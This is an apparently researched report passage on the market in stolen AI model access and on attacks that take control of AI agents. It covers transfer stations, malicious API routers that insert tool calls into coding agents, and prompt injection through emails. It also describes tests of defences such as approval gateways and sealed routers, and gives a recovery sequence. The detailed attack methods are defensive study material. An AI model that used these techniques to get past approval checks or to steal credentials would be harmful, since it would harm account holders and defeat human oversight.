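Suppose 1,000 companies respond to a survey, of which 50 have confirmed an incident and another 450 suspect one. The headline figure would be that half of all companies have had a confirmed or suspected incident. In 40 of the 50 confirmed incidents, an agent deleted the wrong files or shared a document by mistake, with no outsider involved. Only the other 10 companies, 1% of the total, have confirmed that an outsider controlled an agent or used its credentials.

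A security company that surveys its own customers about incidents will hear from businesses that already worry about agents, and it has a commercial interest in a high number. If several employees of one business respond, they may report the same incident several times. A manager may also count a malicious email that a filter blocked as an incident, although the attack failed.

Surveys can also undercount incidents, because a company can't report one it hasn't noticed. An intruder used METR's stolen key for three weeks, and for most of that time METR would presumably have reported no incident.

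## The market in stolen AI access, and how it differs from controlling an agent

The intruder who used METR's key could have sold the model calls he made with it, because stolen access to AI models is easy to resell. Many buyers are developers who want a good model at a low price. They have no use for the key owner's mail or code, and probably never learn whose key they are using.

### How a stolen key reaches its buyers

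A *transfer station* is an API router that resells model access, often through stolen keys or fraudulently opened accounts. Unit 42 found that a large number of them run on a few open-source programs, such as new-api, which log in to the real accounts, switch between them and bill the customers. The freelancer's API key could end up in one like this:

1. A thief copies the key. He might use malware or phishing, or find it in a public repository where she pushed it by mistake.
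2. The station's operator adds it to a pool of keys for the same model provider.
3. A customer buys credit from a seller on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and gets a key that works only at the station.
4. The customer sends a prompt. The station picks an account from its pool, attaches that account's key and forwards the prompt to the provider.
5. The provider runs the model and charges the freelancer. The station relays the answer and deducts a much smaller sum from the customer's credit.

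*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which proposes sealing routers inside protected hardware, reports that lawful routers choose accounts in the same way. These routers also switch accounts when one fails, which helps a transfer station keep working when it loses a key. If the freelancer cancels her key, the station sends the customer's next prompt with someone else's.

Losses can be large because many providers set no usage limit and bill only at the end of each period. Unit 42 handled cases in which attackers put accidentally exposed credentials into a transfer station within minutes, leading to nearly $1 million in charges before anyone stopped them. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect billed $25,000 for unauthorised use and an organisation billed nearly $1 million, which is probably the Unit 42 case. The thief earns much less than the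 victim loses, since $1 million worth of calls sold at a tenth of the official price would bring in about $100,000.

A spending cap limits how much a thief can spend with a stolen key. But Unit 42 warns that an attacker with a privileged developer account can remove the cap, create more keys and switch off the usage alerts. If an attacker gets the freelancer's login to the provider's website, cancelling the one key she knows about may not stop them.

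### Buyers, sellers and prices

According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, Google's threat researchers saw more buyers seeking AI accounts and more sellers advertising them in 2026, and the average advertised price per account more than doubled during the year. SecurityBrief lists Gemini, Claude and the coding tools Cursor Pro and Devin among the accounts in demand.

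When prices rise as the number of sellers grows, it suggests that demand is growing faster than supply. But asking prices don't show whether the accounts sold, and the average would also rise if sellers listed a larger share of expensive accounts.

Kasada, which sells protection against bots, reports a far steeper rise. On the criminal marketplaces it monitors, sales of paid AI accounts went from an average of six a day to 3,845 a day in the first quarter of 2026, while supply stayed about flat. A 640-fold increase in three months is unlikely to reflect the whole market, and a few bulk buyers could explain much of it.

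Some stolen AI credentials are available free. Okta, which sells login software, examined a batch of infostealer data that someone released on Telegram on 2 August 2026 to attract paying customers. The data came from 5,871 infected machines and contained 24 working API keys for AI services, so at most one machine in about 245 held such a key. Login tokens were more common. Okta found 561 for Anthropic accounts, of which 164 had not expired.

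Okta also concludes that most of the machines held AI-related session tokens. That conclusion seems to depend on counting Google's tokens, which came from 4,144 machines and cover every Google service, not just Gemini. The Anthropic tokens came from 404 machines, or about 7%.

The discounts vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* summarises an investigation by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab into transfer stations. Techzine describes an earlier token-jacking campaign. eSentire's *Hackers are celebrating holidays big this year* describes an advertisement for shared accounts, and Okta's *Free tokens for sale* examines Poison Claude, a service that resells Anthropic's models.

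| What the seller offers | Advertised price |
|---|---|
| Claude through Poison Claude | 5% to 15% of the official price per token |
| Claude through Chinese transfer stations | As little as 10% of the official price |
| Model access from the earlier campaign | 40% to 60% below retail |
| A share in someone's ChatGPT Plus account | $6.99 for a month, or $34.99 for a year |

A price this low doesn't prove theft, because some sellers get their supply another way.

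### Accounts that criminals open themselves

Poison Claude's operators say on their website that they can charge customers a fraction of the normal price for calls because they use a pool of accounts with bonus credit from AWS. Amazon was offering new customers $100 in credit that they could spend on AI models, and Okta thinks the operators probably obtained the credit through fraudulent registrations. At 5% to 15% of the official price, $100 of credit brings in $5 to $15, so the business makes money only if an account costs less than that to open or buy.

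A configuration mistake revealed that Poison Claude had 872 active users. Another service, Ecomagent, had fewer than 1,000 and attributed its discounts to credits that AI companies give start-ups. A sample answer in Ecomagent's documentation contained an identifier typical of Google's cloud, but the answers in Okta's test did not, so Ecomagent may have changed suppliers.

When a criminal fraudulently registers an account to get free credit or a trial, the company that offered it loses money. Because the criminal opened the account himself, no other customer gets an unexpected bill or has a stolen key to cancel. He also does not gain control of anyone's agent, because the new account is not connected to a victim's mailbox or repository.

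Criminals have automated much of this work. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a China-linked group that tried to use a script that registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. Okta counted more than 105,000 automated attempts, from just 251 internet addresses, to sign up for an AI video service that offers a free trial.

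Okta's two accounts give different periods for those attempts. Kirk puts them in a single month, which would be about 3,500 a day. The technical report gives June 2023 to July 2026, or about 93 a day. The year 2023 may be a typo for 2026, which would reconcile the two. Neither account gives the number that succeeded.

One seller told Okta that a new account was better than a hacked one because the provider was less likely to shut it down. That sounds right, since a new account has no rightful owner to complain. But he was selling new accounts for $40 each, and Okta found he had a history of cheating his customers.

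### Computing time and authority over accounts

An outsider who controls the freelancer's assistant can act through her accounts, though he may get no computing time to sell. The table compares reselling stolen access with controlling an agent, and leaves out accounts that criminals opened themselves.

| | Resale of stolen AI access | Control of a working agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the outsider takes | Computing time on a paid model | Authority over the accounts the agent can use |
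| Whose name the acts bear | The key owner's, in the model provider's records | The account holder's, wherever the agent acts |
| What the victim loses | Money or credits, and her own use of the model if the provider suspends her | Private data, code, money or other people's trust |
| What limits the gain | Spending caps, rate limits and the price buyers will pay | The agent's tools and permissions, and what the accounts contain |
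| How she notices | A high bill, a usage alert or errors about limits | A change or message she didn't ask for, if she sees it |
| What ends it | Cancelling the key and any others the thief created | Removing the outsider's instructions, code or access; new credentials alone may not help |
| Whether he can sell it to many buyers | Yes, and they can all use it at once | With difficulty, because their orders may conflict |

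Hundreds of people can send prompts through one key without interfering with one another, at least until they reach a limit. But two buyers who shared control of the freelancer's assistant could easily disrupt each other's plans. If one buyer had it delete a repository, the freelancer would notice and shut out the other buyer too, who might have been quietly reading her mail.

Stolen AI access can cause trouble for the key's owner even when the thief only wants computing time. Kirk points out that criminals may use the access for further attacks, which investigators then find harder to trace. If a thief used the freelancer's key to get help with malware, the provider's records would link the requests to her, and she might have to explain prompts she never wrote.

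### The case for one old crime

A thief can choose between these uses after the theft, because an infostealer copies whatever it can find. SecurityBrief reports that some infostealers now collect the configuration files of coding assistants, which may hold API keys in plain text and the settings that determine where model calls go. According to Biometric Update, Google's researchers found a criminals' server that held more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud platforms and AI services, and a dashboard for organising and checking them.

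One credential can also serve both purposes. Google uses a single login for all its services, so a stolen session token that gives access to Gemini could also give access to the owner's mailbox. A credential meant for one purpose can also serve the other. SiliconANGLE reports that in April an attacker used an exposed GitHub token to start powerful computers in a victim's cloud account at the victim's expense. A thief might want the freelancer's GitHub token for the computing time it leads to rather than for her clients' code.

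Criminals have sold such access for years. *Initial access brokers* break into company networks and sell that access to others, who may steal data or demand a ransom. DarkOwl's *What Is Your Data Worth?* reports that the average asking price on five forums rose from about $2,726 in 2024 to $113,275 in 2025, but a few very large listings account for most of the rise. Typical access still costs hundreds to a few thousand dollars.

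Google Threat Intelligence Group says the attackers behind the March compromise of LiteLLM also made money from stolen credentials, by partnering with ransomware and data-extortion groups. The stolen material included the kinds of keys that a transfer station could use, but Google describes extortion, not the resale of model calls.

### The case for two crimes

People who see this as a new crime can point to what a working agent adds to a credential. Suppose an outsider wants one of the freelancer's clients to pay a false invoice. Her model API key would only let him generate fluent text, and even with her mail token, he would still have to work out who owes her money.

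He could instead tell the assistant, which has read her mail, to find the largest unpaid invoice and ask that client to pay into a new account. The assistant supplies judgement, context and the client's trust, none of which comes with a model key.

Judgement has become easier to obtain, though. A thief with her mail token could copy the mailbox and have his own agent study it, perhaps running on a stolen API key. In that case he would use token jacking to get the model and the copied token to get into her mail. He would still lack the assistant's private notes, but he could take his time preparing the fraud, without the risk that her assistant would refuse or mention it to her.

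The two kinds of access also have to be sold differently. One provider's keys are largely interchangeable, so a buyer of cheap calls needs to know only the model and the price. An agent's value depends on its owner, its tools and what its accounts contain. The seller would have to describe these without revealing enough for a rival to find the same agent. This is a real obstacle, but access brokers already sell access to unique companies one at a time, and some of their most expensive listings advertise the victim's high revenue.

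### What the incidents support

The one-crime view fits the reported thefts of credentials better than their reported uses. METR's intruder steered an agent into getting a key, then used the key for computing time, so the same attack involved both controlling an agent and using stolen access. The Drift thief searched business records for any credentials he could use, and most of the malicious packages collected several kinds of credentials.

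The victims' losses depended on what the stolen credential gave access to. A spending cap would have limited the use of METR's key, but it would not have limited the theft of records with Drift's tokens. An account holder therefore needs to know whether a lost key gives access to her data or only to computing time. This matters more to her than whether the thief also sold model calls.

The incidents are much weaker evidence that criminals value a steered agent for its judgement. Steering may still be too unreliable to be worth the effort, or it may happen without being noticed.

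It isn't clear whether anyone has sold control of a working agent. Unit 42 and Okta describe sellers of accounts, session tokens and API keys, but none who offer control of a particular person's assistant. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes forum posts that offer API keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. But these companies see only part of the trade. Okta thinks the half-dozen or so services it found are a fraction of the total, and a seller of something as specific as one company's agent might prefer to sell it privately.

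The demand for Devin accounts comes closest to a demand for control of an agent. Devin is a coding agent that customers can connect to their repositories, so whoever buys a stolen account may get an agent that already has access to the owner's code. A ChatGPT or Claude account with a connected mailbox could similarly come with access to the owner's email. eSentire warns that an AI account wired into a business "can become a remote control for an entire ecosystem". Google's reported findings show that buyers want the accounts, but not that they want the connections, which a buyer looking only for cheap coding help might ignore.

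### When a buyer hands over his own agent

Buyers of cheap access can become victims too. Suppose the freelancer signs up with a transfer station to lower her model bills. To connect her assistant, she replaces the provider's address in its settings with the station's. Poison Claude tells customers to do this with Claude Code. From then on, the station's operator can read everything the assistant sends to the model and change anything that comes back.

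If she asks the assistant to run a client's tests, the model may reply with a call that runs them. The operator can add a second call that reads her token file and sends it to him, and the agent software runs both. He changes the answer after the model has produced it, so the model hasn't been fooled, as it would be in prompt injection, and better training wouldn't help. She gave him this kind of control by changing one address, while other attackers need malware to get it.

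In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) looked for routers that do this. They bought access to 28 paid routers from Taobao, Xianyu (another Chinese marketplace) and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They gave the routers access to secrets that the researchers owned and could monitor, including AWS credentials that served as bait.

| What the routers did | Number |
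|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code | 9: one paid, eight free |
| Used triggers to avoid detection | 2 |
| Used the AWS bait credentials | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency with a researcher's private key | 1 |

Blake Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports that the stolen cryptocurrency was worth less than $50 and that all 17 routers that used the AWS bait were free. Paying for a router may not make it safer. If paid routers misused credentials as often as free ones, there would still be about a 30% chance of finding no misuse among 28 of them. The counts are minimums, because a test can miss a router that waits for a suitable victim.

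An honest router can also expose its customers if it buys its own access from a less careful supplier. To study this, Liu and colleagues leaked an OpenAI key and set up decoy routers with weak security, then watched who used them. The leaked key served 100 million tokens of GPT-5.4 and more than seven Codex sessions. The decoys handled 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions.

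In 401 of those 440 sessions (91%), the agent was running without asking its user to approve each action. If a criminal had run the decoys, he could have inserted commands that those agents would probably have carried out immediately. People who used the leaked OpenAI key were taking computing time from its owner, and some of them were also exposing their own agents' work to the owner.

A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found no malicious insertions in 3,332 answers from 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. The two results don't really conflict. If 9 in 428 routers insert code, a random group of 20 has about a 65% chance of containing none. The study also covered only services with English websites that accepted a credit card or PayPal, which left out sellers who take only cryptocurrency. Its harmless, single requests might not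 have triggered an attack that activates only for an agent with real credentials.

The researchers did find that four routers returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off, but none did so in a repeat test 11 to 18 days later. Seven of the ten routers that charged less than the official price gave different answers from the official model for at least one of the two models, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. Those routers could have substituted a cheaper model or only changed the settings, and with so few routers, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

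For identical requests, five routers reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. Extra tokens can cancel out a discount. At 10% of the official rate, a 1,000-token request with 4,200 tokens added would cost just over half what the official service charges for the original request. The researchers couldn't tell whether the routers had inflated the token counts or sent the model additional text. Additional text would be worse for someone running an agent, because it could contain instructions they never see.

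### What tampering does to a coding agent

Liu and colleagues showed that some routers insert code, but an agent might refuse to run it. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) used their own router to test whether the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode would refuse.

The agents worked on three real bug reports in isolated environments. Fu and colleagues first recorded the model's replies during a normal run. They replayed the recording and altered one reply at a random point, so they could attribute any difference to the tampering. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls, 100 each for running hostile code, adding bugs, leaking private data and bringing in malicious packages. Trying each call on all three bug reports gave 1,200 runs per setting.

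They also altered the replies in four ways. The crudest method removed the model's reply and sent only the malicious call. The most complex method regenerated the reply word by word, blending the model's normal answer with one written to include the malicious call and giving the malicious version a weight of 75%. The table shows the share of malicious calls that each defence blocked.

| How the router altered the reply | Agents approving their own actions | List of allowed domains and packages | Separate AI reviewer |
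|---|---|---|---|
| Sent only the malicious call | 0% | 34.9% | 49.9% to 64.4% |
| Added the call to the genuine reply | 0% | 44.1% | 40.3% to 51.1% |
| Added the call and rewrote the explanation to fit | 0% | 31.1% | 41.5% to 51.8% |
| Regenerated the whole reply | 0% | 30.8% | 39.1% to 50.8% |

All four agents scored 0%. Stricter built-in settings didn't help, for reasons largely unrelated to model quality. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but it enforces this by instructing the model, and the router adds its call after the model has answered. Some agents ask a model to review risky actions, but that request goes through the same router, which can alter the verdict.

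The last two columns come from tests with Claude Code only. The reviewers worked better than the built-in checks partly because they had a direct connection to the model provider. Even so, they missed at least a third of the malicious calls, and some also blocked harmless ones. When Kimi-2.7 Code was the reviewer, 41% to 53% of the calls it blocked were harmless. The list of allowed domains and packages can miss a call that writes a subtle bug into a file, since that call may not involve a domain or a package.

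Users may not notice anything wrong with the work. With the crudest kind of tampering, Claude Code's task completion rate fell by less than one percentage point with two DeepSeek models and by about seven points with Kimi and Qwen models. In one run, the agent was fixing a bug in SQLFluff, a tool that checks database code, when the router made it download and run an outsider's program. No review stopped it, and the run still looked like a plausible debugging session.

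These rates apply to Fu and colleagues' hand-written attacks on three tasks, with one attempt for each combination. The tests left out Claude Code's default mode, in which the user approves actions as they come up. A careful user might have caught the download in the SQLFluff run, because it had nothing to do with the bug. Catching it would be harder if the router had also rewritten the explanation, because the user would then be judging the action by text from the same outsider.

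## Tests of ways to limit and end outside control

A user can't safely approve an action based on an explanation that an outsider may have written. Several research groups have therefore tried to move the check somewhere the outsider can't reach. Others try to make stolen credentials useless. Most of these defences address one form of control and do little about the others.

| Defence | What it addresses | Evidence so far |
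|---|---|---|
| Tokens that expire quickly | Copying | Built and in wide use |
| Tokens bound to a key | Copying | Standardised; tested in a prototype |
| Keys kept by an intermediary | Copying | Built, with few published tests against attackers |
| Agent Authenticator | Copying | Argued for; no full implementation |
| Narrow permissions | Steering | Built; tested without a live model |
| Keeping untrusted text away from the choice of tools | Steering | Built and tested with live models |
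| Approval of single actions | Steering | Built; tested with simulated users and with models |
| Routers sealed in hardware | Tampering in transit | Built and tested |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Tampering with software | In use; attackers have got around them |

### Making a copied credential useless

A credential that expires soon gives a thief less time to use it. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, built a website that gives agents keys lasting two hours, one hour or five minutes, depending on how far the user trusts each agent. To log in, the agent uses its key to compute a code from a random number sent by the website. The key itself is never sent, and a recording of one login can't be used for the next.

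A thief can still do harm with a token that lasts five minutes. At the rate assumed earlier, ten messages a second, the mail thief could take 3,000 of the freelancer's messages in that time, and her whole mailbox within two hours. If he also finds a refresh token, the short lifetime gives little protection. Short-lived tokens also inconvenience the user, because an agent that has to keep logging in is more likely to stop halfway through a long job.

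*DPoP*, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", is a 2023 OAuth standard that binds a token to a key. The agent software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one, and the authorization server ties the token to the public one. With each request, the software sends the token and a proof, signed with the private key, that covers the request's address, type and time. A thief who copies only the token can't sign a proof, and a copied proof won't work for a request to a different address.

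This works only if he can't also copy the private key. Ganesan points out that OAuth and MCP's authorization rules don't specify where the agent software should keep its keys. If the freelancer's private key were stored in a file next to her token, an infostealer would take both.

An intermediary can hold the credential so that the agent never has it. *Caging the Agents* describes a healthcare company that runs a proxy beside each of its agents to hold that agent's keys. The agent sends a request without a key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards the request. An outsider who takes over the agent can still send requests through the proxy, within its limits on destinations, rates and sizes, but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

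The agent must have no way around the intermediary. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a gateway on a separate machine, ranks three remedies. The weakest is a program that warns the deployer if the agent has built-in tools that bypass the gateway. A stronger one puts the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest keeps every secret on the gateway, so a tool that bypasses it has no secrets to use. The gateway passes all 58 of its software tests, including some that try forged receipts and edited logs. However, its developer wrote the tests, and an attacker may try something they don't cover. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a working prototype of a local broker that can also carry out SSH actions for an agent, and a plan for evaluating it.

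The agent loses access to any service the intermediary doesn't support. An intermediary that serves many customers is also an attractive target, as the break-in at Composio showed. Adoption seems patchy, since *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* finds that agent software still handles secrets ad hoc.

### One login with the Agent Authenticator

People can already log in to many websites with a *passkey*, a private key that works for one site and usually stays in secure hardware. Agents can't use passkeys because each login needs a human gesture, such as a fingerprint. Ganesan proposes an Agent Authenticator, a separate program that holds a hardware-protected key for each service an agent uses. The freelancer would first use her own passkey to sign a *mandate* listing the services and actions she allows, the actions that need her approval each time, and an expiry date. If her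 code host supported the design, a push would go like this:

1. The model requests a push. The agent software connects to the code host and takes the host's address from the connection itself, so the model can't supply a false one.
2. The host sends a random challenge that it will accept only once.
3. The authenticator checks that the mandate covers this host and this action, and that it hasn't expired.
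4. If pushes need approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the freelancer's phone, and she signs it with her passkey.
5. The authenticator uses the hardware key to sign the challenge, the host's address, the action and a counter that rises with each login.
6. The host checks all of this against the mandate and issues a short-lived token, bound to the agent's key with DPoP.

| What an outsider has | What he still lacks |
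|---|---|
| The access token | The private key that signs each request |
| A recording of the login | A signature over the next challenge |
| Every file in her home directory | The private key, which never leaves the hardware |
| A program running on her laptop | A signature, if the authenticator recognises that it didn't start his program |
| Control of what the assistant reads | Nothing, for actions the mandate allows without approval |

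The protection against a program on her laptop is weaker than it looks, because most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature. An intruder with administrator rights could also defeat the check.

Ganesan has not built a full version, so there are no measurements of speed, security or ease of use. Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked the theft of credentials through the Nx packages, because the malware would have found none on disk. That may be true of the agent's credentials, but the freelancer's own SSH key and any passwords in her notes would still be on disk. Services would also have to accept the new logins. If she required approval for every push, the assistant couldn't finish a job while she slept.

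### Limiting what a steered agent can do

An agent steered by an outsider still has the right key and uses it from the right machine. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) argues formally that binding a credential to its holder can't remove the confused-deputy problem. The program can still use any authority it holds, whoever prompted the request.

Narrow permissions at least reduce what an outsider can use. In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) built a token that each agent can restrict further before passing it on. The token added 0.22 milliseconds to an MCP call and grew by 340 to 380 bytes with each handover, so the computing overhead is trivial.

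Deciding what to permit is harder. An agent may have to explore before anyone knows what a task requires, so Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing limited exploration first and asking the user for more access later. They also warn that a user's restrictions may not reach the service. A user may allow her agent to send only one summary to Alice, but if the agent's credential permits sending any mail, the mail host would also accept a message to Bob. Similarly, the freelancer can tell her assistant to push only the bug fix, but she can't limit a GitHub token to that change.

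Another approach keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses tools. Suppose the freelancer asks her assistant to forward her latest invoice to her accountant. In CaMeL, the data-tracking system that Choi and colleagues tested, one model plans the steps from her request alone. Another model reads the emails and picks out the invoice but can't call tools. The surrounding software records where each piece of data came from and checks that origin before every tool call. Text hidden in the invoice can't add a recipient, because the planning model never reads it.

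This suits tasks that the user can describe in advance, but works badly for one like "fix the bug the client wrote about", where the assistant has to read the email to find out what to do. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the strictest version made the agent fail more than half of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise complete. That is the clearest measured loss of usefulness for any defence here, and few people would keep an assistant that failed so often.

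A looser version could let untrusted sources answer only narrow questions. But Zhou and Zhang point out that even a yes-or-no answer from such a source to "is this draft approved for external release?" can determine whether confidential data leaves the company.

### Asking the user to approve one action

Many agents pause for approval before they send money or delete files. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that this protects the user only if a hijacked agent can't produce the approval itself and if the approval covers exactly the action that runs. They audited ten toolkits that developers use to build or run agents. They could test eight for whether someone could change an action after the user had approved it, and four allowed this. None of the seven they could test for a limit on the number of approval requests an agent could make had one.

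MCP lets a server ask the user a question through a form, but the server writes the form's text. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests to the user, and both went through once the user accepted. MCP's rules already direct sensitive requests to a different mode.

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway, ASU, to test a stricter design. ASU runs on a separate machine and stores each proposed action. It builds the approval card from the action itself, not from the agent's description, and the user's passkey signs a fingerprint of that action. The gateway then runs the stored copy, so later changes by the agent have no effect.

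The test used a fully hijacked agent and a simulated user who overlooks some details. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Weaker arrangement | ASU |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the arguments after approval | 100%, if the approval doesn't specify the action | 0% |
| Replaying a used approval | 100%, if the approval doesn't specify the action | 0% |
| Describing the action falsely | 100%, if the agent writes the card | 10% |
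| Flooding the user with requests | 100%, without limits on requests | 45% to 60% |
| Splitting a payment into small ones | 100%, without a combined limit | 0% |

Altered arguments and replay never succeeded in the tests because the design blocks them whether or not the user is paying attention. Split payments failed because ASU's default policy requires fresh approval after five actions or $200 in ten minutes, but an outsider could presumably spread the payments over a longer period. Flooding remains a serious weakness because each extra request gives the user another chance to make a mistake. With only 20 trials per setting, flooding's true success rate under the default policy could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

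The card also helps only a user who reads it. In a larger test with 609 task and attack combinations, false descriptions succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the card and 3% with ASU. ASU made no difference for a simulated user who believed whatever the agent wrote, until Kodathala and colleagues removed the agent's explanation from the card. That cut the success rate to 5%. An "allow similar" option, meant to save effort, raised the success rate of one attack on a careless user from 30% to 70%.

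Some agents send approval requests to another model. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models as approvers. All 15 approved an email with a hidden copy to an outsider when they saw only the agent's description, but refused it when they saw the card. Across all attacks, the models caught 30% from descriptions and 98% from cards. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test emails contained placeholder text. Without those cases, the figure would be about 2%.

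Approval prompts demand users' attention more than they slow down tasks. ASU interrupted the user 0.75 times per task on average, and the agent still completed all 97 ordinary tasks. In a simulation of a user who grows tired of prompts, attacks succeeded 35% of the time when the agent asked about everything, 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees, and 62% when it never asked. These figures depend on assumptions about how users tire, and none of the tests involved real people. Approving on a phone gave no measurable benefit over a trusted prompt on the laptop, but none of the attacks tampered with the laptop's screen.

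### Sealing the router and the release process

An approval card can catch an action added by a dishonest API router, but the router has already read the prompt. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* presents AEGIS, a router whose operator can't read or change the traffic. The part that handles prompts and replies runs inside an *enclave*, a protected area that even the machine's owner can't look into. The enclave sends the customer a signed fingerprint of its code. A small program on the customer's machine compares it with the fingerprint of the published code and sends the prompt only if they match. The operator still chooses which account to use and bills the customer.

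The researchers tried four attacks: changing a tool call, swapping a package for one with a similar name, making changes only after a trigger, and copying secrets from the traffic. All four worked on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS.

| Measured delay | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Small request through AEGIS | 5.7 |
| The same request through the same code without an enclave | 3.7 |
| A 4 MB request through AEGIS | 183 |
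| Opening a session, once | 12 |

A model call takes about a second, so few users would notice the added delay. They would lose some convenience, because AEGIS doesn't convert requests from one provider's format to another's. The operator can still see the size and timing of each message, which may be enough to reconstruct parts of a reply.

Adoption is probably the greater obstacle. A transfer station has little reason to install AEGIS, though customers could refuse to use routers without it. Someone also has to check the published code for deliberate flaws. The part that must be trusted is 851 lines long, and when the researchers planted ten flaws in it, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten.

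Software releases need a different defence. Short-lived publishing credentials leave no permanent token for a worm like Shai-Hulud to copy, but a genuine workflow can still publish an outsider's code, as the malicious releases described earlier show. Ganesan proposes that a person approve every release with a passkey. Under that rule, LiteLLM's intruder, who held two engineers' tokens, would also have needed an engineer to approve his release. An engineer might have approved it, because the intruder's repository looked so much like the real one. Approval also slows releases, and a company in a hurry may relax the requirement, as LiteLLM did with its own rules.

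### What revocation stops

Cancelling a credential prevents new uses of it, but some access can outlast the cancellation.

| Credential | How the freelancer cancels it | What may keep working |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub personal access token | Deletes it at GitHub | SSH keys or workflows the thief added |
| Model API key | Cancels it at the provider | Other keys the thief created |
| OAuth grant for her mail | Withdraws her consent at Google | An access token, possibly until it expires |
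| Session cookie | Signs out of all sessions | Tokens the thief created while logged in |
| SSH key | Removes the public half from the service | A connection that is already open |
| Cloud access token | Removes the permissions behind it | The token, if the service doesn't recheck permissions |

Revoking access also can't cancel a request that a service has already accepted, as Zhou and Zhang explain. Suppose the assistant sends a payment and receives no reply, and the freelancer then revokes its access. The assistant can't try again, but she doesn't know whether the first payment went through. She has to ask the bank, and she should treat the money as spent until the bank answers.

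If the assistant has handed the testing to another agent with its own token, stopping the assistant doesn't stop that agent. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) argues that a system needs a rule for when a sub-agent's credential is still valid but the agent above it is no longer trustworthy. The broker that Dantuluri and Sundi built rejects any token derived from a revoked one, and it passed a test of this.

That rule can stop agents that should keep running. Suppose the client's build system has separately authorized the same testing agent. *VERA* (2026) would cut the link from the freelancer's assistant and let the testing agent keep working for the client. If the client cut its link at the same time, the agent should stop. But a system that worked out the result of each cut separately and then combined them would leave the agent running, because each cut alone leaves the other link in place. VERA therefore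 has to calculate simultaneous revocations together. Cutting only the affected link is useful when plans change, but after a takeover it would be safer to stop the testing agent completely until somebody has checked it, because the outsider may have given it instructions too.

A revocation also takes time to reach every service. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol that also covers actions that services accept before the revocation reaches them. But any such protocol needs the cooperation of whoever runs the other agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, note that an organisation has full reach over a system only when it governs every agent in it.

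### A recovery sequence

Suppose the freelancer finds that her assistant's token was used at 02:14 to push a change she didn't request to a client's code. A thief may have copied the token, or the assistant may have followed instructions in an email. She needs a sequence of steps that works in both cases.

1. **Stop the assistant and disconnect the laptop, but don't wipe it.** This ends any steering through the laptop, and the logs may show what happened.
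2. **Switch to a clean device.** Malware on the laptop could copy new passwords and tokens as she creates them.
3. **Cancel the GitHub token, then the mail grant, then the model key.** The GitHub token comes first because it can change several clients' code, while the model key mostly puts her own money at risk. She should also sign out of all sessions and check that the old credentials fail, since Cline once deleted the wrong token.
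4. **Phone the clients.** They can hold back the change and ignore any new payment details. An email might reach the outsider too, or look like one of his.
5. **Remove anything the outsider added.** This includes SSH keys, tokens, connected applications and mail-forwarding rules, which can survive step 3.
6. **Deal with unfinished work.** She should stop scheduled jobs and any agents running elsewhere, and ask services about payments or other requests whose outcome she doesn't know.
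7. **Replace other secrets he could have read.** Cancelling her own tokens doesn't change a database password that a client once emailed her.
8. **Save the logs, then rebuild the laptop and reinstall the assistant.** She should check every skill and MCP server and start with an empty memory. Otherwise, the assistant may follow the outsider's instructions again, with new credentials.
9. **Create new credentials last, and make them narrower.** The client could add a deploy key, an SSH key that works for only one repository. She could also give the assistant read-only access to her mail, set a spending cap and require approval for pushes.

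METR took some of the same steps to recover. It also alerted the model developer and later added spending alerts to its keys where it could, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*.

The freelancer could lose a day or more of work to the sequence, along with everything the assistant had learned about her clients. She could read through its old notes and keep the harmless ones, but a planted note may look like an ordinary fact. If she has good evidence that a thief copied one token from somewhere other than her laptop, she could reasonably skip the rebuild.

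### Gaps in the standards and official guidance

Better standards would make some of these steps easier. Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine standards and token designs with their eight requirements and found that none met them all. The table lists the ones they rate as fully meeting each requirement. SPIFFE gives programs verifiable identities, mutual TLS binds a token to a certificate, and Macaroons and Biscuit are tokens whose permissions the holder can narrow.

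| Requirement | Standards that can fully meet it |
|---|---|
| Authority traceable to a human | OAuth Token Exchange, Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Delegation that only narrows | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Credentials bound to a program | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Quick expiry | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, OAuth Token Exchange, SPIFFE, MCP's authorization rules |
| Automatic key changes | SPIFFE |
| Prompt revocation everywhere | None |
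| Tamper-evident log | None |
| Decisions made outside the model | OAuth 2.1, Macaroons, Biscuit |

After a takeover, the freelancer would need the two empty rows most. Dantuluri and Sundi combined several standards in their broker, but they found no standard way to do this when one agent delegates to another.
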